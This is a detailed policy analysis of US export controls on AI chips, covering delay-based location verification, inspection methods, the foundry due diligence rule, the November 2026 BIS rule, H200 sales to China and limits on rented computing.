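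An unsigned technical outline, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, builds on the IAPS proposal and interviews with seven professors. It describes how a network of landmarks could locate a chip. Each landmark times the chip's response repeatedly, typically 20 times, and keeps the shortest result, since congestion can only add to the delay. The landmarks' distances from the chip are then combined to find the region where it probably is.

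They can get a smaller region than the speed of light alone allows. Landmarks first time messages among themselves, over distances they already know, and draw a curve that relates delay to distance on the real network. The outline suggests a curve with about 95 per cent of the observed distances below it. The price of this precision is occasional error, because one pair in twenty was further apart than the curve allows. If ten landmarks each had a 5 per cent chance of excluding the chip's true location, and their errors were independent, at least one would do so in 40 per cent of checks:

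1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

A system that treated every such disagreement as smuggling would raise too many false alarms to be useful. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, a LessWrong post, tried the method in a few exercises and also identified frequent false positives as a potential problem. The unsigned outline recommends combining measurements in a way that still works when some landmarks are wrong, and flagging a chip only after suspicious readings over hours or days. Where the aim is just to show that a chip is far from China, the simple speed-of-light calculation is safer, because network conditions cannot make it exclude the true location.

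IAPS puts the precision of delay-based methods at between about 10 km and 1,000 km. The outline cites research that achieved accuracy within 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks, and similar precision in the United States with 450. Both regions have dense networks, and according to the outline, anyone running the system would have to test its accuracy in the countries where chips are allowed. In places with fewer cables, internet providers may send even domestic traffic through another country, which makes a local chip look distant.

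Ruling out China is harder still for chips located near it. Taiwan is about 130 km from the Chinese coast at the strait's narrowest point. A landmark on Taiwan's shore there would need a reply within 1.3 milliseconds, including the time to sign it, to exclude mainland China by the speed of light alone. The outline therefore calls for especially dense coverage around Taiwan and suggests authenticated satellite signals as a supplement for data centres near restricted countries.

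### Which parts need a new chip

Advanced AI chips already contain the unique keys that the check requires, but they lack the software to respond to a landmark. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) consider methods that governments and companies could introduce within about a year. They assign the firmware update and the landmark network to designers such as Nvidia and AMD, and would have exporters or end users start each check when BIS requests one. The foundry and the packager don't need to do anything for chips already in use.

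The data centre's operator has to let messages from an outside landmark through its firewall, which would normally block them. According to the unsigned outline, most AI chips have no network connection of their own, so the server's ordinary processor also has to pass on the messages that the AI chip has signed. That processor must not be able to copy the key or sign in the AI chip's place, or the reply would show only where the processor was.

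Other improvements would need a new design, because a software update cannot give a chip a protected key if its designer left no place for one, or harden its circuits against someone who opens the package. Some newer products put the ordinary processor and the AI chip side by side, which limits how far apart they can be. A new design would again involve the foundry and packager, which must build the added circuits. Since each chip receives its identity during manufacture, one of them may also have to load or record the keys on the designer's instructions.

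The hardest part is making chips resist tampering. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, list this as an open research problem because the attackers might include states. Since someone with physical access might be able to extract a chip's key, Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026), propose identifying each chip by small differences in its hardware instead. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

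Engineers have shown that the basic check works on an H100. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* (2025) describes a prototype that a small team of generalist software engineers built in a few weeks from off-the-shelf software. It used the chip's confidential-computing features and needed no new hardware. The Foundation reports no results for a fleet of thousands of chips or for an operator trying to deceive the system, and Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype rudimentary. Nvidia has since developed optional software that works on the same principle, starting with its newer Blackwell chips.

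The expected cost is small for an industry that sells single chips for tens of thousands of dollars. Avellar and Grunewald give under $1 million for the firmware and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for landmark servers, which would be $2.50 to $12.50 per chip each year for a million chips. They credit the firmware and server figures to the 2024 IAPS paper, so these are not an independent check on it. The figures also seem inconsistent with that paper's summary, which says that a software-only scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. None of these estimates comes from a system in operation, and a project that needed staff to investigate thousands of false alarms could cost far more.

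### Satellites, inspectors and cameras

Satellite positioning can locate a device to within a few metres. The device calculates its own position from radio signals and reports the result. IAPS notes that GPS needs unobstructed signals, which are often unavailable indoors, and that equipment costing about $200 can fake them. Locating a chip from nearby mobile masts or wifi would normally mean adding an antenna to the chip itself. IAPS thinks such methods are probably good enough for a company that fears being caught, but not for a buyer with a strong reason to cheat. A hard-to-fake method accurate to the nearest 100 km is therefore more useful for export controls than an easily faked one accurate to the nearest 3 metres.

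Other methods involve looking at the chips. Avellar and Grunewald rate how reliably each would detect a violation and how much access it requires. They based the ratings on their own judgement and did not test the methods. They give a dollar estimate only for the delay-based check.

| Method | Effectiveness | Access required | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay-based check | High | Not invasive | Firmware under $1m; servers $2.5m–$12.5m a year |
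| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Inspectors' time and travel |
| Random return request | High | Relatively invasive | Storage and trained staff at US posts abroad |
| Walkthrough by video, directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive | Auditor's and operator's time |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only | Secure cameras and monitoring |
| Export documents | Low | Not invasive | Document review |

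Avellar and Grunewald regard on-site inspection as the only fully established method in the table. An inspector compares serial numbers in the building with those reported to BIS. But a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro alleges that the conspirators shipped servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the machines work and, for stronger proof, to have a powered-on chip attest to its identity. This combines two of the methods, because the inspector knows where the machine is and the chip's key shows which chip it contains.

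Inspecting by video is cheaper than travelling to the site, but the operator could stage the scene or replace the live picture with AI-generated video. An auditor can make this harder by asking staff, without warning, to hold up a code or walk to a particular rack. Fixed cameras can also carry their own cryptographic keys and be placed so that each is in view of another. This approach is modelled on nuclear monitoring, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency uses cameras in tamper-indicating containers.

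The same agency's early inspections concentrated on particular facilities, and it missed Iraq's secret nuclear-weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Inspectors of AI chips would face a similar problem if they checked only the data centres they already knew about. They would also need a list of what each building should contain. BIS has licence applications and export filings, but these record shipments, not current stocks, and its general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Data centres in the validated end-user scheme had to keep such logs, but BIS has ended the scheme, according to Holland & Knight. That removed one of the few existing models for such a list.

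A random return request requires the owner to send chips in for inspection instead of having inspectors visit. BIS would pick serial numbers from a registry and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. Because the deadline is short, a chip that arrives on time was probably in the country when the request came. BIS could reduce the burden by lending a replacement while it examined the original. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

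How well this works depends on how many chips BIS calls in. If a fraction q of an owner's chips has left the country and BIS requests n at random, the chance that it asks for at least one missing chip is approximately

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Avellar and Grunewald argue that the disruption would be small because data centres replace faulty chips anyway. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which about 0.45 per cent a year needed replacement. For an owner with 10,000 chips, that is about 45 a year. If BIS requested five more, it would have a 97 per cent chance of catching an owner who had moved half the chips, but only a 41 per cent chance if the owner had moved a tenth. If 1 per cent were missing, BIS would need about 300 requests for a 95 per cent chance, nearly seven times the normal number of replacements. So the method can't detect small losses while keeping disruption low, and the "high"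 rating fits best where a whole shipment has disappeared. The same arithmetic applies to an inspector who checks a random sample of serial numbers.

The main advantage of a delay-based check over the other methods is that it can test every connected chip every day, rather than just a sample. Avellar and Grunewald would use it for initial detection, then send in cameras or inspectors when something looks wrong.

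### Chips in transit, honest servers and unknown users

A chip must be installed, switched on and connected before it can respond to a landmark server, so it cannot respond from a crate or a warehouse. Many diverted chips may never reach the data centre named in the export papers. The check then shows only that an expected chip has not responded, which is useful mainly if a registry records when and where it should have.

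Once chips are running, the result depends on the landmarks and the network between them and the chip. Someone who controlled a landmark could falsify its timings, and someone with exceptional network equipment might defeat distance estimates based on ordinary traffic. IAPS accepts that moderately and highly capable adversaries could manipulate a delay-based system. It expects most others to be deterred by the expense and the risk of discovery, especially if they had to fake locations for thousands of chips that a registry also tracked. Avellar and Grunewald's "high" rating is harder to defend for state-linked buyers, whom their definition includes. They themselves describe ways to evade the check, and the H100 prototype does not establish how well a real system would resist those methods.

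Knowing a chip's correct location also doesn't reveal who is using it, as in CSIS's example of the chip in Singapore. The unsigned outline excludes chips rented through the cloud and chips made in China.

### Backdoors, kill switches and privacy

Nvidia and its trade associations object to the compulsory location checks proposed in the Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that Nvidia sees backdoors (hidden ways into a device) and location tracking as the same commercial problem, because both could make overseas customers trust it less. The Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, two industry bodies, called the proposed requirements "burdensome" and asked for a technical feasibility review before Congress legislated.

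Chinese officials have also raised security concerns. In 2025 China's cyber regulator met with Nvidia about the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quotes the regulator as claiming that American AI experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown in Nvidia's chips.

The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, responds to the feasibility objection by quoting Nvidia's statement that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop". It argues that the check would reuse existing security features and introduce no new hardware vulnerabilities. For data centres that are kept offline, it points to periodic on-site audits, which the bill would allow.

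The answer on hardware is sound but incomplete. Signing a random number does not require the chip to accept commands from outside, and designers could publish the procedure for others to examine. But the update would still add software to a machine that holds valuable models and data, and any new software can contain mistakes. Nvidia's admission that it could build the feature also does not show that the feature would withstand attack. A sensible feasibility review would check the software for mistakes and test the feature against attack, and it need not delay a voluntary trial.

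The Heritage Foundation says that a delay-based check can confirm a chip's location without sending any additional data, and the owner would not have to share its models or customer records. But the timings and the registry would still reveal how many AI chips each company had and roughly where they were. A cloud company may regard that information as a commercial secret, and a foreign government may regard it as a military one. O'Gara and colleagues list privacy among the unsolved problems in designing such systems. Privacy would depend a good deal on whether Nvidia, BIS or an independent auditor owned the landmarks, and on how long the owner kept the results.

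The fear of a kill switch is the hardest objection to dismiss. The Foundation for American Innovation is right that neither the bill nor a delay-based check requires one. But IAPS discusses disabling or slowing chips whose location an owner cannot verify, and the unsigned outline says chips that throttle themselves after failed checks would create "powerful compliance incentives". A false alarm could then stop a hospital's computers instead of only prompting a telephone call. The US government could promise to keep location checks separate from remote shutdown, but a buyer in Riyadh or Kuala Lumpur would have to trust later administrations to keep that promise.

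## 2024 to 2026: end-use duties placed on chip factories and packagers

A location check works only if the chip's designer has added software for it, so it doesn't help when a restricted company designs the chip itself and has a foundry make it under another company's name. TSMC appears to have unknowingly made dies for Huawei this way. BIS responded by requiring factories and packagers to establish what they were making, and for whom, before shipping it.

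### The dies in Huawei's processor

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes apart electronics to study them, found a TSMC die inside Huawei's Ascend 910B processor. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020. After TechInsights alerted it, TSMC informed the US Commerce Department and halted shipments to a Chinese customer whose order matched the die. Reuters identified the customer as Sophgo, a chip designer affiliated with Bitmain, a maker of Bitcoin mining machines. Sophgo said it had never done business with Huawei, directly or indirectly.

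The published estimates of how many dies TSMC made are indirect. CSIS attributed its figure of more than two million to government sources. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, said that TSMC had made almost three million chips matching Sophgo's order and that they had probably ended up with Huawei. The Ascend 910C, the 910B's successor, contains two such dies, so three million would be enough for at most 1.5 million 910Cs, if Huawei could also get enough memory.

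The chip's power, as well as Huawei's involvement, should have stopped the order. After BIS revised its thresholds in October 2023, a processor this powerful needed a licence for any buyer in China. If TSMC had classified the chip correctly, later shipments would have required a licence even if Sophgo had been the real customer. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes the general weakness, which is that a Chinese company could give the factory the wrong classification code for its chip. A front company outside China had less need to lie about the chip, because most non-Chinese buyers could order a powerful one without a licence.

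BIS began with a letter to TSMC in November 2024, telling it to stop shipping AI processors made at 7 nanometres or below to Chinese customers. Using a letter meant BIS did not have to write a new regulation. In January 2025 it put Sophgo on the Entity List. In April Reuters reported that TSMC might have to pay a penalty of $1 billion or more, since the law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions. TSMC said it was cooperating with the Commerce Department and warned investors that a foundry's place in the supply chain limits what it can know about the final use and user of its chips.

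### How a factory clears a chip

In October 2023, BIS introduced new red flags to help foundries recognise restricted designs from countries of concern, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. A company that sees a red flag must ask questions, but it decides when the answers are good enough. In January 2025, BIS gave foundries a more definite procedure in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the foundry due diligence rule.

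The rule applies to OSATs and to "front-end fabricators", which ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* defines as companies that form the circuits on the wafer, as TSMC does. When either kind of company wants to ship a logic chip made at the "16/14 nanometer node" or below, it must presume that the chip belongs under 3A090.a, the entry for the most powerful processors, and that its designer intended it for data centres. A node is a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers mean newer generations. Factories also make phone processors and car chips at these nodes, so the presumption covers those too.

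WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) describes three ways the company can overcome the presumption. One depends on who designed the chip. The other two depend on who packages it and how many transistors (tiny switches) the finished package contains.

An "approved" or "authorized" designer can attest that the chip's performance is below the limits of 3A090.a. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), a chip is over those limits if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres, and BIS uses it to catch small chips that a buyer could combine into a large system.

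Approved designers are those on a list that BIS publishes. The first version had 33, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek. To join, a company must apply to BIS. The End-User Review Committee, made up of officials from several US departments, decides on each application.

Authorisation was meant to cover other companies while they waited. According to the law firm WSGR, a designer qualifies if it has its headquarters in Taiwan or in a country in BIS's groups A:1 or A:5, which consist largely of American allies. Neither the designer nor its ultimate parent may be located in Macau or a D:5 country. The designer must also complete a customer vetting form, which the factory passes to BIS. Originally, meeting these conditions was enough only until 13 April 2026, after which a designer would also have to apply for approval and would keep its authorised status for only 180 days. Four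 days before that deadline, BIS published a rule moving it to 31 December 2026.

A factory that packages the die itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, can overcome the presumption by confirming that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. A packager on BIS's approved list can do the same. If the package contains no HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The higher limits allow for ordinary chips gaining transistors, but most large AI processors don't qualify for them because they use HBM.

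Nobody counts the transistors individually. The factory multiplies the area of each die by the number of transistors that its process can fit into a square millimetre, then adds the results for all the dies in the package:

N = D₁A₁ + D₂A₂ + …

where D is the density of the process and A the area of the die. BIS calls N the "aggregated approximated transistor count".

The factory must also report to BIS every quarter on the chips it makes for authorised designers if the chips fall under 3A090.a or it must presume they do. BIS's *Reporting requirements for “front-end fabricators” producing “applicable advanced logic integrated circuits”* allows it to leave out designers that are also on the approved list. BIS learns from the reports and vetting forms about customers it has not yet examined. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* notes that BIS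 created separate lists for approved designers and approved packagers. There is no list for factories, so a factory's right to state the transistor count depended on where it packaged the chips.

If none of the three routes is available, the factory has to treat the chip as a controlled AI processor. Until November 2026, whether the factory then needed a licence depended on the destination and the buyer.

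### What BIS changed in November 2026

Under the 2025 procedure, a Chinese chip designer could not become authorised, but TSMC could still make its chip at 5 nanometres if the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors and an approved packager finished it. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) lists this as one of three ways for a Chinese company to obtain computing power that it could not lawfully buy, along with renting chips abroad and smuggling them through another country. BIS's interim final rule of November 2026 (RIN 0694-AK50), known mainly for its limits on data centres, addressed all three.

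According to The National Law Review (2026), BIS removed both of the transistor-count routes that factories could use for designers located in country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The change also covers designers whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these countries, so factories have to check both locations. A factory can generally accept an attestation from such a designer only if the designer is approved or authorised.

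BIS also added a licence requirement to section 744.23. A factory or packager now needs a licence to send a 3A090.a chip anywhere in the world if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorised. Previously, the need for a licence depended mainly on the chip's destination and buyer. A sale to a German buyer that once needed no licence now needs one if the designer lacks the right status.

The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) quotes some of the rule, whose summary requires foreign foundries, among others, to carry out "robust due diligence on their customers". The text of the rule keeps the presumption for logic chips made at 16/14 nanometres or below, unless an approved designer attests otherwise, but the chip must also meet transistor-count criteria.

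That last condition has caused some confusion. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* says the rule may now restrict even a chip with fewer than 30 billion transistors and no HBM. The National Law Review's account supports this reading for designers in the affected countries, since a low transistor count can't help them once BIS has removed the routes that relied on it. But Tom's Hardware wrongly presents the 16/14-nanometre presumption as new. It dates from January 2025, and few people outside the industry noticed it because most ordinary chips could overcome it.

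### Two start-ups with 5-nanometre chips

Suppose a start-up in Singapore designs a chip that recognises objects in pictures from security cameras. TSMC makes it at 5 nanometres on a die of 70 square millimetres. If the process fits 140 million transistors into a square millimetre, which is close to published estimates for TSMC's 5-nanometre process, the count is

140 million × 70 = 9.8 billion

The chip performs 40 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, counting multiplications and additions separately. Its TPP is therefore 40 × 8 = 320, about a fiftieth of the H100's.

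Before 19 November 2026, the start-up could not clear the chip with its own statement, because it was not on the approved list and Singapore is outside the groups whose companies can be authorised. But TSMC could send the dies to an approved packager in Taiwan, which would confirm that the package had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The presumption would then no longer apply, and the chip could go to camera makers in Germany or Japan without an AI-chip licence.

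Since that date the packager's confirmation has not helped, because the designer is in Singapore. TSMC has to presume that a camera chip with a TPP of 320 is a data-centre processor, and the new part of section 744.23 requires a licence to ship the chip to any destination. The start-up can apply to become an approved designer or wait for BIS to license the shipments. Making the chip slower would not help, because its real performance was not in dispute.

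Suppose a Dutch start-up, also unlisted, designs a chip that directs traffic between servers. Its 300-square-millimetre die has 42 billion transistors at the same density, so it cannot qualify by transistor count, even under the higher limits for later years. But the chip does little arithmetic, and its TPP is only 1,000. Because the Netherlands is in the eligible country groups, the start-up completes the vetting form and attests to the TPP itself. TSMC passes the form to BIS and includes the chip in its quarterly reports.

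The November rule keeps this route open but makes it less secure for the start-up. From 1 January 2027, the start-up will stay authorised only if it has applied for approval, and only for 180 days. If BIS has not decided by then, TSMC will have to presume that the chip is a controlled AI processor and will need a licence to ship it anywhere. The same will apply immediately if a Chinese company buys the start-up.

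The Singapore chip has less than a quarter of the other chip's transistors and about a third of its score, but it faces stricter treatment because of where its designer is based. Holland & Knight says designers headquartered in Israel, which is not among the five newly listed countries, cannot become authorised either. The firm expects immediate disruption for any that BIS has not already approved.

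### What a factory can measure

A factory knows the exact area of a die, because the area determines how many fit on a wafer, and it knows which process it used. It can calculate the transistor count from these two facts without relying on the customer, as it must with a classification code supplied by the designer. An AI processor with a die of 600 square millimetres, made on a 7-nanometre process with about 90 million transistors per square millimetre, would have 54 billion transistors. If the die in an order like Sophgo's was about that size, the order would have failed the test whatever the customer had written on the form.

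The count is a poor guide to how powerful a smaller chip is. An H100 die measures 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 15,824 ÷ 814, or about 19.4. Imagine a designer who keeps the H100's proportions but shrinks the die until it has just under 30 billion transistors. At 140 million per square millimetre the die would measure 214 square millimetres, and the TPP would be

214 × 19.4 ≈ 4,150

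This is below 4,800, but the chip still exceeds BIS's limits because its TPP is above 1,600 and its performance density is above 5.92. Passing the count removes the presumption without changing the chip's actual score, so a dishonest designer could use an accurate count to disguise a controlled chip. That gives BIS a good reason to distrust the count when the designer is Chinese, but a weaker reason to distrust every small chip designed in Brazil or Thailand.

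Memory is harder for a factory to check than area. Engineers can see in the layout whether a die has the circuits needed to communicate with HBM, but the memory itself is attached later. If the factory sends bare dies to its customer, it doesn't know what the finished chip will contain. A designer can also divide one large processor into several dies. Two dies with 28 billion transistors each would pass if tested separately, but the combined chip would fail with 56 billion. BIS therefore bases the test on the finished package and accepts the count only from a company that does the packaging. Even the packager can't see how the chips are used later, such as when a server maker mounts eight of them on one board.

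A chip factory knows much less about its customers than about the chips it makes, and measuring a die cannot show who owns the customer. The factory has the customer's registration papers, bank details and delivery address. It can ask who owns the customer, but an owner can hide behind relatives or a shell company, or buy the customer after the factory has finished its checks.

Comparing new orders with the designs of blacklisted companies might also have helped in Huawei's case. TSMC made the original Ascend 910 until the cut-off in 2020, so its engineers had worked with a related design. The comparison might have revealed a resemblance that would not be apparent from the transistor count or a customer form. However, foundries promise to keep each customer's designs secret, and a competent engineer could rearrange a layout to make the comparison less useful.

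The factory cannot observe the workloads a chip runs. The designer's attestation under the foundry rule covers what the chip is, and the vetting form covers who ordered it, but neither includes a promise about which models anyone will train on it.

CSIS concluded that the foundry rule and the AI Diffusion Rule together closed most of the loopholes, because a chip could leave only with an attestation from a designer or packager that BIS had vetted. That was reasonable for the rules as written, but BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule. The foundry rule on its own made it harder to lie about the chip, but did much less to stop a non-Chinese front company from buying a controlled chip openly. The worldwide licence for unlisted designers now covers part of that gap.

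### Delayed shipments and lost orders

The November rule first affected companies that had nothing to do with Huawei. The Vanguard USA, citing Tom's Hardware and Nikkei Asia, reports that TSMC held several shipments for Chinese and non-Chinese designers while it reviewed their compliance. TSMC has not confirmed this. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that the company said only that it knew of the new rules and would comply where they applied. An industry source told Nikkei that the rule would delay many chip developers around the world and hurt start-ups in several Asian countries. Morrison Foerster mentions a 30-day exemption for goods already in transit, but it is conditional and does not cover wafers still in the factory.

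Chinese designers may permanently lose some of their access to TSMC's advanced processes. The Straits Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that TSMC will halt some orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtains a US licence. Chinese AI-chip designers would mostly have to use 28 or 40 nanometre processes, without HBM or advanced packaging. TSMC loses these orders, and Chinese foundries gain customers who can't go elsewhere, much as SMIC gained Huawei after 2020.

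SIA (2025), the trade association of the American chip industry, had already asked BIS to consider the commercial consequences when it commented on the original rule in March 2025. Its members get roughly 70 per cent of their revenue from customers abroad and spend about a fifth of revenue on research, so lost foreign sales would leave less money for new designs. The industry therefore has a lot at stake in exports, but these figures don't measure the cost of the foundry rule, because they include chips that the rule doesn't touch and designers that BIS has approved. The complaint about delay is credible, but the size of the damage is not yet known, partly because no one has published the number or value of the shipments that TSMC held in November 2026.

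BIS defended the 2025 rule as a response to public requests from companies and a way to help foundries and packagers comply. This defence has some merit, because a foundry that relies on vague warning signs can lose a billion dollars for missing one. Under a presumption with fixed ways to overcome it, the foundry knows what evidence to collect. BIS also made a concession on timing by extending the designers' deadline by more than eight months.

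The defence is weaker for the 2026 changes. In its press release, BIS (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, and that its purpose is to stop Chinese companies from getting round the controls by renting computers abroad. The release doesn't mention foundries. A designer in Singapore had a well-defined, cheap way to clear a small chip, and BIS has replaced it with an application whose outcome and timing the designer can't predict. The approved list favours companies large enough to have joined it early, many of them American.

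A lower limit on transistor count might have met BIS's concern with less burden on companies. At the H100's performance density, a 5-nanometre die must be smaller than about 82 square millimetres to keep its TPP under 1,600, which corresponds to about 11.5 billion transistors. BIS could have let approved packagers clear chips below that number for designers in the five newly listed countries. This would have cleared the Singapore camera chip but not the shrunken H100. BIS would have to lower the limit as designers got more arithmetic out of each transistor, and it might still refuse the route to Chinese companies. Although the rule is already in force, companies can propose changes of this kind until the comment period closes on 19 January 2027.

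Chip designers are unlikely to escape the rule by changing foundry, because Samsung and Intel also use American equipment at their leading-edge plants and BIS applies the same presumption to them. Even a start-up in Singapore that has never dealt with an American official must now satisfy BIS before any of the three foundries will make its chip.

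## 2025 to 2026: conditions on chip sales and on rented computing power

The foundry rules apply before a chip leaves the factory or packager. After that, US officials depend on information from the companies that buy and run the chips. BIS has offered these companies access to chips in return for records and customer checks, and President Trump added a payment to the US government for sales to China.

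### Quotas and approved data centres

BIS opened its validated end-user scheme to foreign data centres in autumn 2024. An approved company can receive controlled goods without a separate licence for each shipment, so an operator that expects to buy chips for years can negotiate once. To qualify, a data centre had to describe its customers, security and suppliers. It then had to keep an inventory log, report to BIS every six months and admit US officials for on-site reviews, which gave BIS a running record of its equipment.

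The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have made this approval much more valuable. It extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world, then exempted some countries and capped sales to others. Buyers in 18 allied countries and territories could order almost freely, while China and the other arms-embargoed countries remained barred. Every other country would get a quota of 790 million TPP over three years, or about 50,000 H100s. Small orders did not count towards this quota. According to the National Law Review (2026), a customer could receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, which the White House described as roughly 1,700 advanced chips.

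A company with validated status could buy beyond its country's quota, which gave data centres a reason to accept inspections they might otherwise have refused. American and allied cloud companies could get a single approval for all their sites if they kept no more than 7 per cent of their AI computing power in any one rationed country and no more than 25 per cent in all rationed countries combined.

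In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, so the exchange was never tested. The announcement came amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies, according to Morrison Foerster. In November 2026 BIS formally removed the country tiers and the validated end-user scheme for data centres. The general validated end-user programme survives, according to the National Law Review.

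### The terms for H200 sales to China

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory. It has the same TPP, about 15,800, and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. Both figures are below the ceilings in BIS's January 2026 policy (21,000 and 6,500).

Under that policy the exporter must show that sales to China will not delay American orders or take foundry capacity away from them. For each product, the total computing power shipped to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received. The buyer must have procedures for screening its customers, and the exporter must explain how the buyer will keep out unauthorised remote users. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they go to China.

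The testing requirement helps the government collect the 25 per cent of sales that Trump had announced the United States would receive. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but they have to enter the United States for testing, and the government charges a 25 per cent import tariff when they do. This avoids a direct tax on exports, which the US Constitution forbids.

American officials would learn less from these terms than they learned from the ZTE settlement. The laboratory can confirm that a chip is no more powerful than declared, but its work ends before the chip reaches China. The buyer's procedures are a form of end-use attestation, but the published policy did not require anything like the access to premises and staff that ZTE had to give its coordinator. The tariff raises revenue but gives officials no information about how anyone uses the chip.

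By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers on these terms, including 150,000 to Tencent and 75,000 to Alibaba. These figures come from licensing records that a congressional committee chairman released on 19 November, as described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If all the chips had been H200s, the rule on quantities would have required about 1.76 million to go to American customers first.

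None of the approved chips had shipped by that date. Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the company announced this on an earnings call and told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it had earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October. Neither account gives the number of H200s, if any, delivered between May and the halt.

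The records also raise doubts about how carefully BIS examined the buyers. Tencent and Alibaba are both now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. A *New York Times* investigation, summarised by Lau and colleagues, found that the roughly two dozen approved buyers and server assemblers included firms tied to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's military. Such ties do not prove that a buyer would have misused the chips, but once the chips were in China, BIS had little to rely on besides its judgement of the buyer.

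### How much a Chinese company can rent

A Chinese company that could not import an H100 chip could still rent one in Malaysia. The National Law Review describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose in the ranking of importers of advanced American chips as operators there built data centres to serve Chinese customers. BIS's November 2026 rule limits this business in a new section of its regulations, 744.24.

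An exporter needs a licence to ship chips if it knows at the time that they are going to a foreign data centre that gives, or will give, companies based in Macau or a D:5 country access to more than 12 million TPP in total. Companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places count too.

As worked out earlier, 758 H100s are enough to exceed the limit, and the same is true of H200s. That is 95 of the usual eight-chip servers, which together draw about one megawatt before cooling. BIS's guidance of May 2025 had told exporters to look closely at data centres above ten megawatts. The National Law Review calculates that newer chips reach the limit in smaller numbers:

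| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

An operator cannot always stay below the limit by splitting a customer's computing across several buildings, because BIS adds together the computing power of "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and workloads as a single system. If a Malaysian company with 2,000 H200s in Johor rents 500 of them to a Chinese AI developer, those 500 chips total 7.9 million TPP and no licence is needed. If it rents the same developer 300 more at a site near Bangkok and runs the two sites as one pool, the total rises to 12.7 million TPP and new chips for either site need a licence.

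If the sites were separate, the exporter might still need a licence for the Bangkok one. BIS now says that a control from 2023 applies when a Chinese company is the exclusive or primary remote user of a data centre, with more than 50 per cent of its computing power. If the Bangkok site had only 500 chips, the developer would be using 60 per cent of them, and BIS would expect the exporter to have a licence even though the site was far below the 12 million limit.

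The limit applies to the computing power a data centre provides at once, not to the total work a customer does over time. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours to train its V3 model in 2024, on a version of the H100 with slower connections. At that rate, 757 H100s could train the same model in about five months without reaching the limit, if they were in a data centre at least twice that size. The rule would mainly slow down companies that want to train much larger models or train quickly. It also leaves out data centres inside the United States, because their chips were never exported.

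### What the seller and the operator must find out

BIS presumes that an exporter had knowledge if the data centre withholds information about its customers, so the exporter can't protect itself by not asking. The data centre's checks must cover indirect as well as direct ownership and control. BIS cites corporate restructurings and spinoffs as the reason. Without this requirement, a Chinese company could rent computing power through a subsidiary it had just sold to a friendly investor.

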